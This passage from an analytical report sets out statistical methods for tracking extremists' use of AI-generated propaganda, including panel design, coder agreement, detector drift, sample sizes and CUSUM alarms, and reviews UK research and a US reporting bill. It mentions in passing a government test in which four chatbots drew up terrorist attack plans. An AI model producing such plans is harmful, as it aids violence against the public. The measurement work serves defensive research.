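The AI share needs the most careful design. Researchers would collect every post, or a random sample of posts, from a panel of accounts chosen without regard to AI use. They would draw the panel from a list divided into official outlets, supporter outlets and individual supporters on each platform. Without those divisions, a shift in who posts most could change the overall share even if every group's habits stayed the same.

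If a panel of 200 accounts loses 5 per cent of its members a month, only about 108 are left after a year, and those are probably the more cautious ones. Researchers can keep the panel at full size by replacing each lost account with a random draw from a reserve list compiled by the original rules. When the same person returns under a new name, the new account can take the old one's place. Publishing the series for surviving accounts alongside the series for the refreshed panel would help, since a gap between the two would show how much removals affect the result. Researchers have to collect data daily to capture material before it is removed.

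Deciding which posts are AI-made calls for two coders who work separately. When AI posts are rare, the coders' rate of agreement is misleadingly high. Suppose each coder flags 20 posts out of 1,000, but only 10 of those are the same posts. They agree on 98 per cent of all posts but on only a third of the 30 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.49 here, where 1 is perfect agreement.

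The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many AI posts both coders missed. Each coder flagged 20 posts and 10 of these were the same, so each caught half of what the other found. If each also caught half of all the AI posts, there are about 40, of which the pair found 30. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by catching, marking and recatching fish. The method assumes that the coders' misses are independent and their flags correct. In practice both will miss the most convincing fakes, so 40 would be too low.

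As coders and detectors improve, they find more AI-generated posts, which can look like growth in AI use. If the true share of AI posts is 2 per cent in two successive years, a detector that catches half of them flags 1 per cent in the first year, and a successor that catches three quarters flags 1.5 per cent in the second. Running the new detector on the first year's saved posts gives 1.5 per cent for both years and removes the false rise. Researchers must therefore keep the files themselves, because a new detector cannot analyse a hash or a link. The law may require them to do this through an archive that has permission to hold terrorist material.

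Even after re-scoring, last year's share may come out relatively high and hide real growth, because detectors tend to recognise the output of older models more easily. One remedy is to add unmarked test items to every batch, some with a known human maker and some whose makers have said which recent AI tool they used. The proportion that coders and detectors get right gives a running estimate of their error rates, which the correction formula needs. Shuffling posts from both years into one batch also helps, because coders who expect AI use to have risen may otherwise label more of the recent posts as AI-made.

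Search effort also has to stay constant. Researchers need to look for new outlets for the same number of hours, at the same time of day and with the same search terms, and keep a log that outsiders can inspect. When a method has to change, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to get a conversion factor. If the old search finds 100 items in a month and the new one finds 160, they can multiply earlier totals by 1.6, as statisticians do when they link an old price index to a new one.

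Platforms will change in the meantime. Wilton Park's *Artificial intelligence, online platforms and extremist content* (2026) records that participants at an April 2026 conference worried about falling standards of moderation and about how little governments and researchers can see. Weaker moderation leaves more posts up to collect, so the volume of propaganda would seem to rise. The AI-made share of posts would be less affected, provided that platforms remove AI-made and ordinary posts at similar rates.

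### How many posts a panel needs

Suppose the AI share is 1.3 per cent, the figure for the seven British accounts, and researchers want to know whether it has doubled to 2.6 per cent. They need enough posts in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power), and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level). The standard formula for two independent samples, with p₁ and p₂ as the two shares, is

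n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent would take about 7.85 × (0.0128 + 0.0253) / 0.013², or roughly 1,770 posts in each period. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1.3 to 1.6 per cent, would take about 25,000 posts per period.

Imperfect detection also raises the number of posts needed. With a detector that had the error rates of Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best general-purpose model in the test by Yu and colleagues, a doubling of the true share would raise the flagged share only from about 2.4 to 3.1 per cent. To detect that rise, researchers would need around 7,250 posts per period, four times as many as with perfect detection, and would have to assume that the detector's error rates had not changed.

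Posts from one account also resemble each other, because its owner either likes AI images or doesn't. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of posts per account and ρ measures how alike posts from the same account are, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical). The differences among the seven British accounts imply a ρ of about 0.004. That sounds negligible, but it adds up when each account supplies hundreds of posts. With 100 accounts, about 1,900 posts per period would still be enough to detect the doubling. With 20 accounts it would take about 2,700. With seven, no number of posts would do, because even an unlimited supply would carry no more information than about 1,750 independent ones.

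An estimate of ρ from seven accounts is very rough, and bursts such as Britain First's rally posts would raise it. Following the same accounts in both periods lowers it, because an owner's stable preference for AI appears in both samples and cancels out. Either way, adding accounts to a panel helps more than collecting more posts from the accounts already in it.

### Adding up small excesses

Comparing two periods requires waiting for the second to end. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, can be updated every month because it keeps a running total of deviations from the expected level. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in the 1950s for factory inspection, where a machine can drift slightly out of adjustment without producing an obviously bad batch.

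The method keeps a running total of how far each month exceeds the baseline, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary variation:

new total = old total + this month's items − baseline − allowance

If the running total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so a quiet year can't offset a later rise. The total triggers an alert when it passes a threshold.

Suppose an outlet network averages 40 items a month, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a month from the average) of 6. Researchers want to catch a lasting rise of 6 items a month. The usual allowance is half of that, 3, so only monthly output above 43 adds to the running total. They set the threshold at 24, which is four standard deviations.

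| Month | Items | Items minus 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 44 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 39 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 47 | +4 | 6 |
| 7 | 44 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 49 | +6 | 13 |
| 9 | 46 | +3 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | +7 | 23 |
| 11 | 48 | +5 | 28 |

The alarm sounds in month 11. Output averages about 40 in the first four months and 47 in the next seven. Even the highest monthly total, 50, is less than two standard deviations above the baseline, and an outlet could reach it by chance.

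A lower threshold catches a rise sooner but gives more false alarms. If monthly values vary independently and follow a bell curve, the averages for this network are roughly as follows.

| Rule | Average wait between false alarms | Average time to catch a lasting rise of 6 items |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 18 | 118 months | 6 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 24 | 336 months | 8 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 30 | 930 months | 10 months |
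| Any single month above 58 | 741 months | 44 months |

The last row shows the common rule of reacting only to a month three standard deviations above normal. It catches sudden jumps well but takes more than three and a half years, on average, to detect a modest, lasting increase.

Real propaganda will produce more false alarms than this, because campaigns create runs of busy months that raise the total just as a trend would. A baseline estimated from only twelve months could also easily be 1.7 items too low, in which case a threshold of 24 would produce a false alarm about every five years instead of every 28. Tracking more series adds further false alarms. Seven indicators for each of three movements make 21 series, which together would produce a false alarm about every 16 months at a threshold of 24 and about every 44 months at 30. For a programme of that size, the higher threshold seems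 worth the extra two months' delay.

### Setting thresholds before the data arrive

Anyone who picks a threshold after seeing the data can choose one that shows a change or one that doesn't. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the threshold in advance. To set it, they start with the smallest change that would alter somebody's decision, which might be a doubling of the AI share for a platform deciding whether to train reviewers on AI material. They then measure ordinary variation over the baseline period, decide how many false alarms they can investigate, and read the threshold off a table like the one above. Sceptics and people who expect a surge could agree on the threshold, since neither group yet knows which side the result will favour.

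The published rule should also cover what happens after an alarm. The first step is to check whether the search method, the coders, the detector or a platform's policy changed while the total was climbing. The second is to compare the extremist series with one that AI should not affect much, such as genuine battlefield footage, and with ordinary users of the same platform. If the AI share also doubles among football fans in the same months, the extremists' doubling may only reflect the general spread of AI that Wells anticipated, though it could still matter to the people who have to remove the videos.

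If a panel of seven accounts shows no increase, that is weak evidence that none occurred. But if a panel had a good chance of catching a doubling within a year, and two years pass without an alarm, its owners can fairly say that the share it tracks has probably not doubled. To support that claim, they need to state in advance how large a change the panel could miss.

### Waiting for an inflection point

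*Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) forecasts "inflection points" at which generative AI could significantly increase risk. The briefing paper, from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, combines the views of government practitioners with published research. It covers malicious code, radicalisation, and weapons and attack planning, and takes into account what the technology can do, how ready malicious actors are to adopt it, and wider conditions in society.

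CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* describes an inflection point as a moment when risk rises non-linearly because of a technical breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new application. Its examples for radicalisation are more socially aware and persuasive models, and better retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up outside documents before it answers and so tailor a message more closely. Slower influences include demographic change and people's growing reliance on AI.

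Lists like this tell analysts where to look but are less useful for timing. Output that grows by 10 per cent a quarter has no inflection point, where the curve changes the way it bends, so it could double several times while an analyst waits for a turning point. A capability can also arrive without extremists making much use of it. By 2026 AI was out-persuading elite debaters in text conversations, which closely resembles the persuasiveness that CREST lists, yet no published count shows a resulting surge in recruitment material. This supports the attention that Janjeva and colleagues pay to readiness, which is also where the evidence is thinnest. CREST cites research finding that 85.6 per cent of AI evaluations examine what models can do, 5.3 per cent how people interact with them and 9.1 per cent their effects on wider systems.

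CETaS does not appear to have published a direct update to the forecasts. Its closest later work concerns emergencies. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the centre warned that people were using AI after terrorist attacks and other crises to spread disinformation and incite violence, and called for a dedicated British response plan. If ministers wrote such a plan, the obvious indicator to include would be the time from event to release.

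### The American reporting bill

The United States has come closest to making regular assessment a legal duty. The *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Director of National Intelligence, to report to Congress on terrorists' use of generative AI within a year of enactment and annually for five years after that. Each report would analyse incidents from the previous calendar year in which a foreign terrorist organisation or an individual used or tried to use AI to spread violent extremist messages and recruit, or to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department would publish the unclassified part and brief the relevant committees within 30 days.

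The bill has not become law. A House committee approved it 21 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, according to LegiScan's legislative database entry, *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). It went to the Senate's homeland security committee the next day. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a companion bill in June 2026, which went to the same committee. In *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026), Scott's office presented the companion bill as a way to keep Americans informed of the threat. LegiScan recorded no further action on either bill as of September 2026.

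Little time remains to pass the bill, because unpassed bills lapse when Congress's two-year term ends in early January 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce it again. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, the committee's incoming chair, will devote one of her first hearings to AI risks. A government test in which four leading chatbots drew up attack plans prompted the hearing, so propaganda may not be the priority.

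Heath objects that the reports would only monitor the threat and place no duty on the companies that build the models. The bill also has gaps as a monitoring tool. It asks for incidents, the unit of a case report, but does not say whether one supporter's 25 anime videos count as one incident or 25. It does not ask how much material officials examined or require them to use the same method each year. The reports could cover American extremists as individuals but not domestic groups, which can't be designated foreign organisations. The public report on an event in January would come more than a year later.

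Heath proposes a permanent channel, perhaps inside GIFCT, through which AI companies, platforms and governments would pool and check reports of terrorist misuse. These reports could provide data for several of the seven indicators if the channel's members agreed to count ordinary cases as well as notable ones.

Six annual totals would also be too few to reveal a slow change. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the cumulative-sum method needs about eight observations to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, so the programme would probably end before it detected the rise. If each report included monthly counts and the number of items officials had reviewed, the same six years would yield 72 observations.
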